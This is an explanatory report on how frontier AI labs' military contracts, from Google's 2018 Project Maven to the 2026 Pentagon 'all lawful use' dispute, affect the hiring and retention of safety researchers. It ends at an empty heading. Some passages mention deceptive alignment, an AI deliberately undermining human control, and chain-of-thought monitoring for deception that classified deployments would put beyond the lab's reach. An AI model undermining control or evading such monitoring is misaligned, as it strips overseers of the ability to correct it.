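# Effects of defense work on recruiting and retaining AI safety researchers

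## Which staff and which military work are in question?

Over the past few years, most frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started supplying those models to the US military. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI are the best-known labs. Some of their employees have protested against defense work, and some have resigned. Defense work here means supplying models, cloud services or engineering to armed forces or intelligence agencies. Critics and defenders of the contracts disagree about how defense work affects the staff who are supposed to keep AI safe.

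Critics say that defense work drives safety-minded staff away. In their account, a researcher joins a lab to reduce the harm that AI might do, learns that the lab lets the military use its models without restriction, and leaves for a university, a nonprofit or a rival lab. Others with the same outlook never apply. The staff who remain are less likely to object to the lab's next risky decision. Such a change in the workforce, caused by who joins and who leaves, is called a selection effect.

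Defenders also rely on a selection effect, but in the opposite direction. A military customer expects its suppliers to guard secrets and plan for hostile states, so a lab that wants the business has to hire people who know how to do that. OpenAI counts such people among the safeguards in its agreement with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), the company said that staff with government clearance to handle classified information would work with government personnel. If these recruits bring careful habits, the whole lab might become more careful.

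Defense work may also have little effect on whether safety researchers join or stay, because pay, colleagues and opinions about how best to reduce the risks of AI may matter more to them. Safety staff have left labs for other reasons. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left by August 2024. OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network eighteen months later. Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms, has lost people too. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) mentions a researcher who quit the company on September 8, 2026, citing the industry's attitude toward safety and its record.

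The two selection effects could also happen together. A lab could lose ten safety researchers and hire ten security engineers in the same year, and its total headcount would not change.

### Safety researchers, security staff and objectors

Safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misbehavior, misuse or loss of control. For example, they test whether a model deceives its users, or build monitors that detect when a model does something nobody asked for. Security staff protect a lab's models, systems and secrets from theft, intrusion and sabotage, mostly by spies and criminals. The skills overlap less than the words "safety" and "security" suggest. A lab can get much better at protecting a model from theft without getting any better at telling whether the model is safe to use. This is a problem for the optimistic claim, because military contracts most obviously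 bring in security staff.

Engineers with ethical objections are harder to count because they are grouped by opinion and can work on anything from cloud software to chip design. Many of them object to only some defense work. Their main red lines, or uses they refuse to support, are mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former Google employee, who says the issue catches such people off guard because they took jobs in general-purpose technology and did not necessarily expect to end up at a defense contractor.

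Some safety researchers share these objections. Others don't object to military use of AI but think current models are too unreliable for some of the tasks. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason for its red lines, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, which is a safety argument, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, a moral argument that would hold even if the models worked perfectly. A safety researcher who resigns over a military contract could have either kind of reason.

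### How many safety researchers the labs employ

The available count of safety staff is rough. It comes from a second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, of Olson's (2026) March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The summary gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the workforce. OpenAI has about 200 of them and xAI has two or three, which would leave roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

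Neither the counting method nor the definition of a safety role is public. The tally may include policy staff and content moderators, in which case there are fewer safety researchers. By this tally, one resignation would remove about half a percent of OpenAI's safety staff, or one percent of its safety researchers if only half of those 200 people do research. At xAI, it would remove a third or a half. The percentages can greatly understate the loss of someone who leads a team or a line of research, because they don't account for seniority.

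Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's 2026 Pentagon deal, and Nolan reports that the number later reached around a thousand. Olson's tally for all four labs is well under half of that, so most of the signers must have had other jobs. A petition this large is good evidence about engineers with ethical objections but rather weak evidence about safety researchers.

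### How the labs came to work for the Pentagon

Google and OpenAI both once had rules against military uses. In 2018, after staff protests, Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and published principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI at first prohibited all military applications and changed its policy in 2024.

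Anthropic also moved early, signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026) describes it as having been the only large commercial AI maker with models approved for Pentagon use, through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir. Although Anthropic is now famous for refusing the Pentagon, it was a military supplier too, so comparing its staff with OpenAI's means comparing staff at two suppliers that accepted different limits.

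The military work varies. OpenAI's agreement covers models that run on classified cloud networks and excludes "edge" systems, which can include aircraft and drones. But Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's models are part of an entry in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms, where they would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. xAI is competing in the same challenge. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini, Google's main model family, are still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. The researcher was more worried that contracts signed now may set the terms for much more capable systems later.

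"Any lawful use" terms, also called "all lawful use" terms, became the center of the dispute in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put them into its AI contracts. They let the government use a model for any purpose it considers lawful, and the supplier gives up the right to forbid particular lawful uses.

How much this concedes depends on what the law allows, and the law is fairly loose on both red lines. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may buy commercially available data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Existing Pentagon policy on weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which falls short of the ban on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon also has a practical argument, since a model that refuses a task mid-operation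 could cause the operation to fail.

Anthropic had kept two prohibitions in its contract, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the later court opinion that gives these dates. The two sides were somewhat closer than their public quarrel suggested. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered to include some of Anthropic's wording, but that Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside at will.

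On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for vendors whose products might endanger military systems. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. By May, according to Nolan, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted "any lawful purpose" terms or something similar. Only Anthropic had refused. The contracts are not all the same. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, while Google's has only statements of intent on these points, which outside experts consider unenforceable. OpenAI's deal still led to dissent among its staff and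 at least one senior resignation.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

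On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that would not allow these uses, and it rejected the retaliation claim that had succeeded in San Francisco. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on October 13 (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's Claude models out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the wider bans no longer apply.

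### What would count as evidence

Applications are the earliest sign of an effect on recruiting. If defense work repels safety researchers, their applications to a lab should fall after it signs a contract, relative to a lab that turned down the same terms. The labs hold those numbers, but outsiders can see whom the labs want to hire. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with a database that includes staff numbers. The postings are useful for assessing the claim about security staff, but they cannot show who decided not to apply.

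Accepted offers reflect the choice more directly, especially when a candidate holds offers from two labs with different military terms. Even then, comparisons with Anthropic are hard to interpret. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so a candidate weighing its offer after March 2026 had to consider its finances and sudden fame as well as its red lines.

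Departures are the most visible outcome, but they are easy to overinterpret. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, each with a one in ten chance of leaving in an ordinary year. About 20 will leave, but chance alone will often move the total anywhere between 12 and 28, so five extra resignations over a military contract would not stand out. The reasons people give for leaving are therefore more informative than the totals, although many people give no reason, and those who give one may have had several.

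Both claims are ultimately about the make-up of the remaining staff, which can change without any resignations. According to Mentat, OpenAI was reportedly planning in March 2026 to nearly double its headcount within the year. If the company did that and kept the same 200 safety staff, their share of the workforce would fall by almost half.

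## What did the 2018 Project Maven protest change at Google?

The Maven protest was an early test of whether defense work drives staff away. Employees' objections almost certainly influenced Google's decisions to drop the contract and to pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The protest's effect on who joined or left the company is much less clear, and most of the protesters known by name were not safety researchers.

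### What Google supplied

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the software was initially meant to detect up to 38 categories of object in the footage. The military could also use it to track individuals as they came and went. The Pentagon had reportedly been using the system against the Islamic State since December 2017.

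Google was a subcontractor on Project Maven. Its contract ran for 18 months from September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google told Conger and Cameron that it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The company said the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only." Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) pointed out that the military could have used free software without Google's help.

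Opponents of the contract described a bigger project. An organizer using the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff in June 2018 that Google was going to build a surveillance system with an interface like Google Earth, showing analysts people, vehicles and buildings in real time. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin who led a team working on Google's cloud infrastructure, gave a similar account to Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022). She said a colleague told her in late 2017 that her team would have to help build data centers cut off from outside networks so that Google could process classified information. If Nolan is right about the data centers, Google was planning for much more than a pilot on unclassified data.

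Project Maven was a small contract for Google at first. The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives two figures from inside the company: $9 million, or possibly $15 million over 18 months. Google's revenue in 2017 was $110 billion. But a Google official in Washington expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, and some managers hoped it would help the company win JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud computing contract.

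### From an internal post to a public letter

Some staff objected as soon as Google signed the contract. By January 2018, Kim said, at least a dozen teams knew about it. A group of objectors from several parts of the company, including the cloud division and the AI research groups Google Brain and DeepMind, had complained through official channels and to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. The human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns, so the objectors described the project on Google's internal social network. Most employees first heard of Maven that February, according to Kowitt's *Inside Google’s Civil War* (2019).

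The objectors then helped put together an open letter to Google CEO Sundar Pichai. South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018) reproduces its opening: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers wanted Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that Google and its contractors would never build "warfare technology."

About 100 people signed on the first night and 1,000 within a day. At a company meeting, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this sort of work, and asked what voice she had besides asking questions there. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question was her voice. Kim recalled that almost everyone found the answer tone-deaf, and that another five or six hundred people signed that day and a thousand more the next.

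Published totals for the letter range from 3,100 to almost 5,000, mainly because people kept signing it. In *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, Shane and Wakabayashi reported more than 3,100 signatures on April 4, including dozens from senior engineers. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in May, and Fortune more than 4,000 on June 2, the day after Google announced that it would drop the contract. Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. About 4,000 people had signed by the time of Google's announcement, or 5% of the roughly 80,000 employees that Business Insider reported at the time.

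Management tried to reassure staff and mostly failed. It held three two-hour meetings on Maven, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Organizers made sure someone asked about the project at every weekly company meeting, and joked about it on an internal meme generator. Executives had described Maven as a one-off, but on April 12 the news site Defense One reported that it was a pilot for more military work and part of Google's push to win JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. At one of the meetings, an employee of thirteen years told executives that she no longer trusted them.

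### Who resigned, and why

Gizmodo reported in May 2018 that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. The New York Times reported only "a handful," while Tarnoff and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, both give "dozens." Gizmodo's figure is the most credible, because several of the people leaving spoke to its reporter and its sources described an internal document in which many of them explained their decisions. Fortune's "at least a dozen" agrees with it. The final number was probably a little higher, since Girl Geek X reports that Laura Nolan left in June, after Gizmodo's count. Even if the true figure was twice as high, fewer than 1% of the signers left.

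Many of the employees who resigned had several reasons. Some told Gizmodo that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military projects. Others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. One concluded that they could no longer recommend Google as an employer, and then wondered why they were still there.

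Tyler Breisacher, a software engineer who left on April 20 after more than six years, told Business Insider that he had thought about leaving long before he heard of Maven. He was already unhappy that Google had sponsored a conservative political conference and that YouTube had flagged videos on gay and transgender topics as inappropriate. Maven finally prompted him to resign. A simple count of resignations over defense work would include him, but he might well have left within a year or two anyway.

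Laura Nolan's case is closer to a pure objection to military work, because her job would have supported later stages of Maven. She argued against the project with nearly every senior person she could reach. She left even though Google had already conceded. The AI principles that the company published in June finally prompted her decision, because she thought they left room for the same kind of surveillance. She also expected to speak more freely from outside.

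Neither Breisacher, who worked on a compiler, nor Laura Nolan was a safety researcher. The press reports do not break the dozen down by job, and the AI safety field was much smaller in 2018. Kim's mention of Google Brain and DeepMind shows that AI researchers were among the early objectors, but it does not show what they worked on.

Laura Nolan was a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep Google's most important services running and respond when something breaks. Kowitt found that such engineers led much of the staff organizing at Google in this period. Their work has something in common with safety research. They look for weaknesses, challenge plans that seem unsafe, and review failures without blaming individuals so that people will report mistakes. These habits seem useful at a company deploying AI, even in people who know nothing about how models misbehave.

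Among the well-known protesters, Meredith Whittaker came closest to being a safety researcher. She led Google's Open Research group and cofounded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She left Google in July 2019 (Daily Maverick, *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company*, 2019), more than a year after the company agreed to drop Maven. By then she had also helped organize a walkout over sexual harassment and accused Google of telling her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her. Because Maven was only one of several disputes, her departure is weak evidence that defense work by itself drives such people out.

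Google also lost staff over Dragonfly, a non-military project to build a censored search engine for China, which the news site The Intercept revealed in August 2018. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, told Kowitt that he was the sixth or seventh person to cite Dragonfly as a reason for quitting. That is not far below the number who quit over Maven. In both cases staff complained about secrecy as well as the project itself, so some of the Maven resignations may have had as much to do with how Google made the decision as with the Pentagon.

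### The weapons pledge

On June 1, 2018, Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the Maven contract run out in March 2019 and would not seek another. This was less than the signers wanted, since Google would keep working on the project for nine more months.

The AI Principles followed on June 7. *AI at Google: our principles* listed four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy. Google ruled out weapons and anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people," as well as technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms." It also ruled out technologies likely to do more harm than good and those that conflict with international law and human rights. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and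 rescue.

These rules may not have excluded Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage is mainly meant to save analysts time, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target, so the answer depends on how one reads "directly facilitate." The surveillance clause is even vaguer. Peter Asaro, an academic who had written to Google in support of the protesters, said in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that the international norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drones are all in dispute. Laura Nolan thought that in practice those norms amounted to whatever the United States and its closest intelligence allies wanted to do. Staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google gave them a narrower pledge that it could interpret for itself and that lasted less than seven years.

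### Why Google gave way

Google did not explain its decision in detail, and the protest coincided with several months of bad press. Pichai later played down the pressure from staff, saying "We don't run the company by referendum." He added that he had listened to the people who were building AI. This fits the New York Times report that many of Google's top AI researchers saw Maven as a first step toward using AI to kill. A few specialists whom Google could not easily replace may therefore have influenced the decision more than the 4,000 signatures did. If so, that is relevant to frontier labs today, where safety researchers are also few and hard to replace. But this inference rests on one remark by a chief executive who had good reason to say that petitions don't work.

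The concession was also fairly cheap. Even the larger estimate of the contract's value was about 0.01% of Google's annual revenue. Google risked its chances of winning much bigger Pentagon deals, but it had not won any of those yet.

The Pentagon continued Maven after the protest. Palantir eventually built the system, according to a TechYes article about journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the program. The article also reports that AI systems, chiefly Maven, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its assault on Iran. Journalists have also found it harder to learn about the program, which became exempt from their freedom-of-information requests soon after the controversy at Google, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book.

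### Did the protest hurt recruiting?

The evidence on recruiting consists of pledges, a few personal accounts and one staff survey. None of the press reports or interviews about the protest gives figures for applications or accepted offers at Google.

The most direct threat to Google's recruiting came from students. In early June 2018 the Stanford Solidarity Network, a campus activist group, started a pledge not to interview with Google until it fully withdrew from Maven and promised not to develop military technology. The Stanford Daily's *Amid drone program controversy, students boycott Google internships* (2018) reported 52 signatures on June 5. Gizmodo's *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google in Protest* later reported nearly 100, and Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reported more than 100. Niloufar Salehi, a computer science PhD student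 and one of the first to sign, had been getting emails from a Google recruiter. She told Gizmodo that refusing together seemed more effective than complaining to the recruiter, especially since the students' skills were in high demand.

The number of recruits Google lost because of the student pledge is hard to estimate. Several signers had interviewed or interned at Google, so some were realistic candidates. Salehi said that other students agreed but did not sign because of their immigration status or confidentiality agreements with technology companies. But signers whom Google was not going to hire gave up nothing by pledging. Of the first 26 signers of MoveOn's *Students Pledge to Refrain from Interviewing with Google*, 14 listed their field as computer science, and the others included a chemical engineer, a civil engineer and an economist. The reports contain no information on whether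 anyone turned down an interview.

Far more academics than students took a public position, but they promised less. The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, organized through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), had 1,179 signatures by June 25, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google cofounder Larry Page as a graduate student. The academics called on Google to end its Maven contract, renounce military technology and support a ban on autonomous weapons. They did not pledge to refuse jobs or research money from Google, or to steer their students elsewhere. Some may have done so privately, and a professor's advice could influence a young researcher more than a petition.

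During the Maven dispute, a few Google employees declined to interview or recruit candidates, which they called interview strikes. Kowitt does not say how many took part or whether the strikes delayed any hires.

Google's 2018 staff survey is the closest thing to a measurement of the protest's effect, and it covers only people who already worked there. 9to5Google reports that 82% of respondents planned to stay for the next year, one percentage point fewer than the year before, although confidence in Pichai and his team had fallen by 18 points to 74%. The fall in confidence also reflects Dragonfly and the harassment scandal, and satisfaction with pay dropped by 11 points in the same survey. With 89% of employees responding, the results are good evidence against a general exodus but very weak evidence about small groups. If 200 AI researchers had all decided to leave a company of 80,000, the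 share planning to stay would have fallen by a quarter of a point.

### Limits on internal organizing

The Maven campaign depended on Google's unusually open internal communication. Organizers used the internal social network to reveal the project, a mailing list to coordinate, and the weekly company meetings to question executives. All three later became less useful to organizers.

Google's weekly meetings were the first thing to change. In August 2018 someone leaked a discussion of Dragonfly to a New York Times reporter, who tweeted it while the executives were still speaking. Colin McMillen, an engineer who left the following February, told Kowitt that after this nobody would say anything interesting at the meetings. Google said it had relied too much on one weekly hour and began trying single-topic meetings. By May 2019 it had also issued guidelines requiring a trained moderator for every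 internal online group.

Laura Nolan told Fortune in 2026 that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organizing was now harder. She thought the company had learned this from Maven. But she had left by then, and Google had other reasons to act. In 2017 an engineer's memo about women in technology had set off bitter arguments on the same channels, and people then leaked colleagues' comments to right-wing websites, which led to harassment and threats. Google presented the 2019 guidelines as a way to reduce incivility. Maven may have strengthened the case for restrictions that the company would have introduced anyway.

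Google also became more willing to punish protesters. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at its New York and Sunnyvale offices against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them and Google fired 28 people, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024), which campaigned for the fired workers to be reinstated. The Maven organizers had mostly used letters, questions and memes, so Google may have responded more harshly in 2024 partly because the sit-ins were more disruptive.

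## How did Google staff respond to the end of the weapons pledge and the 2026 Pentagon contract?

DeepMind's staff had more reason than most Google employees to expect that armed forces would never use their work. According to TIME, when Google bought the London AI lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders made Google promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner reports that Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, remembers the condition slightly differently, as covering "military or intelligence purposes."

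The promise weakened as Google took closer control of the lab. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their technology, but the board met only once. Google then replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles, which allowed sales to military customers. The lab's leaders asked for more autonomy in 2021 but did not get it. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. By 2024, Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's technology to several governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. One employee told TIME that the lab may once have been unhappy about defense contracts, but that "this isn't really our decision any more."

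### The 2024 letter

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab according to TIME, signed a letter dated May 16, 2024, a month after the Nimbus sit-ins. The signers wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They linked to reports about Project Nimbus but wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict. They also wrote that they believed the lab's leaders shared their concerns.

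Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the signers at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service. Her answer was mostly about DeepMind's own projects, so it largely missed the signers' concern about Google's customers. Several Google workers had told TIME that the company has limited insight into what government customers do on its cloud, so it might not be able to tell whether they were breaking the terms. By August, according to four people with knowledge of the matter, Google had met none of the demands.

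Ibrahim also told staff that she had joined Google and stayed because of its record on safe and responsible AI. She was defending her employer, so her statement is weak evidence about retention, but it suggests that DeepMind's management thought the argument would appeal to staff.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Google dropped the pledge on February 4, 2025, in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post is mostly about other topics and never mentions weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the new principles with the old ones to see what was missing.

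Under the old version of its *AI Principles*, Google weighed benefits against risks when a technology might cause harm, but it excluded weapons and surveillance that broke international norms, however large the benefits. The new version has no such exclusions. Google now weighs all its work case by case, asking whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks," and it still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also considers whether a project needs custom research or uses general-purpose technology, which favors contracts for an existing model like Gemini. Google had warned at the end of the old version that the list of exclusions might evolve.

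Google gave two main reasons for ending the pledge. The first was that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used by countless organizations and covered by common standards from bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should win it, and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security." The first reason explains why Google might find a weapons rule hard to apply, but not why it would abandon the rule for systems that are plainly weapons.

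Hassabis denied that much had changed. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In April, Perrigo (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies that Hassabis cannot have removed the prohibitions and left the principles unchanged. Turner is right about the text, since the old weapons rule did not depend on weighing benefits.

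Safety researchers had some reason to welcome the same blog post, in which Google also announced a stricter Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. The new framework covered deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A researcher who cared only about that risk could have thought Google was becoming more careful, even though colleagues who had joined because of the weapons pledge would have thought it was becoming less so.

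Most of the evidence on how staff reacted when Google ended the pledge in February 2025 comes from later accounts. In November 2026 a DeepMind employee told WIRED that the lab had "made a big deal" of its principles and red lines when the employee joined. WIRED dates the start of the lab's union drive to the end of the pledge. This suggests that some people had considered the pledge when they accepted their jobs, though nobody has measured how many.

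### The petitions of 2026

Protest picked up again when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" terms from Anthropic. On February 26, the day Anthropic refused them, Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to support its rival, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart emoji. Turner then organized a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 members of DeepMind and Google's research staff signed it within a day or two. The New York Times reported that the signers asked Dean to stop any deal that crossed "these basic red lines," which were much the same limits Anthropic was defending.

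According to the Times, the petition's signers explained in a footnote that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but had left this out to improve their chances. The petition's demands are therefore the minimum that 250 people could agree on, and some of them may have objected to much more of Google's defense work.

Far fewer people took a public position. In March, employees of competing labs filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Dean signed it, but only 18 signatures came from DeepMind. Turner, who recruited eight of the 18, blamed the short notice. That is probably part of the explanation, but the petition to Dean was also rushed. The petition was internal, and signing a court filing against the US government is a bigger step.

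In late April staff heard rumors that Google was about to sign the Pentagon contract, and some of them wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified AI work. The letter had more than 560 signatures when they published it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The total soon passed 600, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that it had reached about a thousand. Google had signed the contract at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, within about a day of the letter's publication, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

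Google never announced the deal internally, and Turner learned of it late that night from a group chat. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that a week later many colleagues still did not know about the contract, and some had not heard of the letter. In 2018 the Maven organizers had been able to tell most of the company what was going on.

Staff were also in a weaker position than in 2018. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry had reduced employees' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. The DeepMind researcher made the same point about automation. If they are right, the number of signatures in 2026 understates staff opposition, because people who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign.

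### What the classified contract allows

Google signed the deal as an amendment to an existing Pentagon contract. Outsiders know its terms mainly from The Information, the technology news site that broke the story. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose." Work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to a Jerusalem Post article based on Reuters reporting.

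One sentence covers the two red lines. According to PYMNTS, the parties agree that the system is not intended for, and should not be used for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." The experts Nolan consulted consider this wording unenforceable. It is also ambiguous, because the condition about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the parties have not expressed disapproval of mass surveillance that a human supervises.

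Two further clauses limit what Google can do if it disagrees with the Pentagon. The company has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, took this to mean that Google must remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

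OpenAI seems to have kept more control than Google. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract also gave at least some guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the assurances.

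The clause on filters affects safety researchers more directly than the rest, because some of them build the safeguards that Google has now agreed to change on request. Turner has another objection, which could worry even safety researchers who are happy to work with the military. Google's safety plans rely partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. Classified networks are cut off from Google's systems, so Google's staff could not monitor the models there, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do it. Turner is guessing about how the Pentagon will run the models, and the government could train its own monitors.

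The old weapons pledge might not have prevented the contract, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people. The surveillance rule would have been harder to reconcile with the deal, since Google had promised not to deploy AI for certain kinds of surveillance and then gave up its right to veto them. Even so, under the old principles staff could quote a specific promise to management. After February 2025, they could only argue that Google had weighed the risks and benefits badly.

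### Google's defense

Google defended the contract openly, which it had been reluctant to do with Maven. In a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), it said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supplying AI for national security. Google told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so, although the DeepMind researcher said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. According to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026), Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, responded to employees' concerns.

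Google said that it still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." It also said that providing access to its commercial models through an API was a responsible way to support national security. This did little to reassure staff who worried about oversight. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and it can run inside a classified network where Google cannot see those requests.

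Google could also point out that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms. It had lost little by dropping Maven, which was a pilot project. By April 2026, refusing might have exposed Google to the same treatment as Anthropic, and its sales to the government and its contractors are far larger than that pilot.

Some evidence suggests that Google still turns down military projects on ethical grounds. It withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm challenge on February 11, 2026, officially citing a lack of resources, but Bloomberg reviewed records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Such a review works when the customer describes the project in advance, but under the classified contract the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it is using Gemini for.

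### The union drive in London

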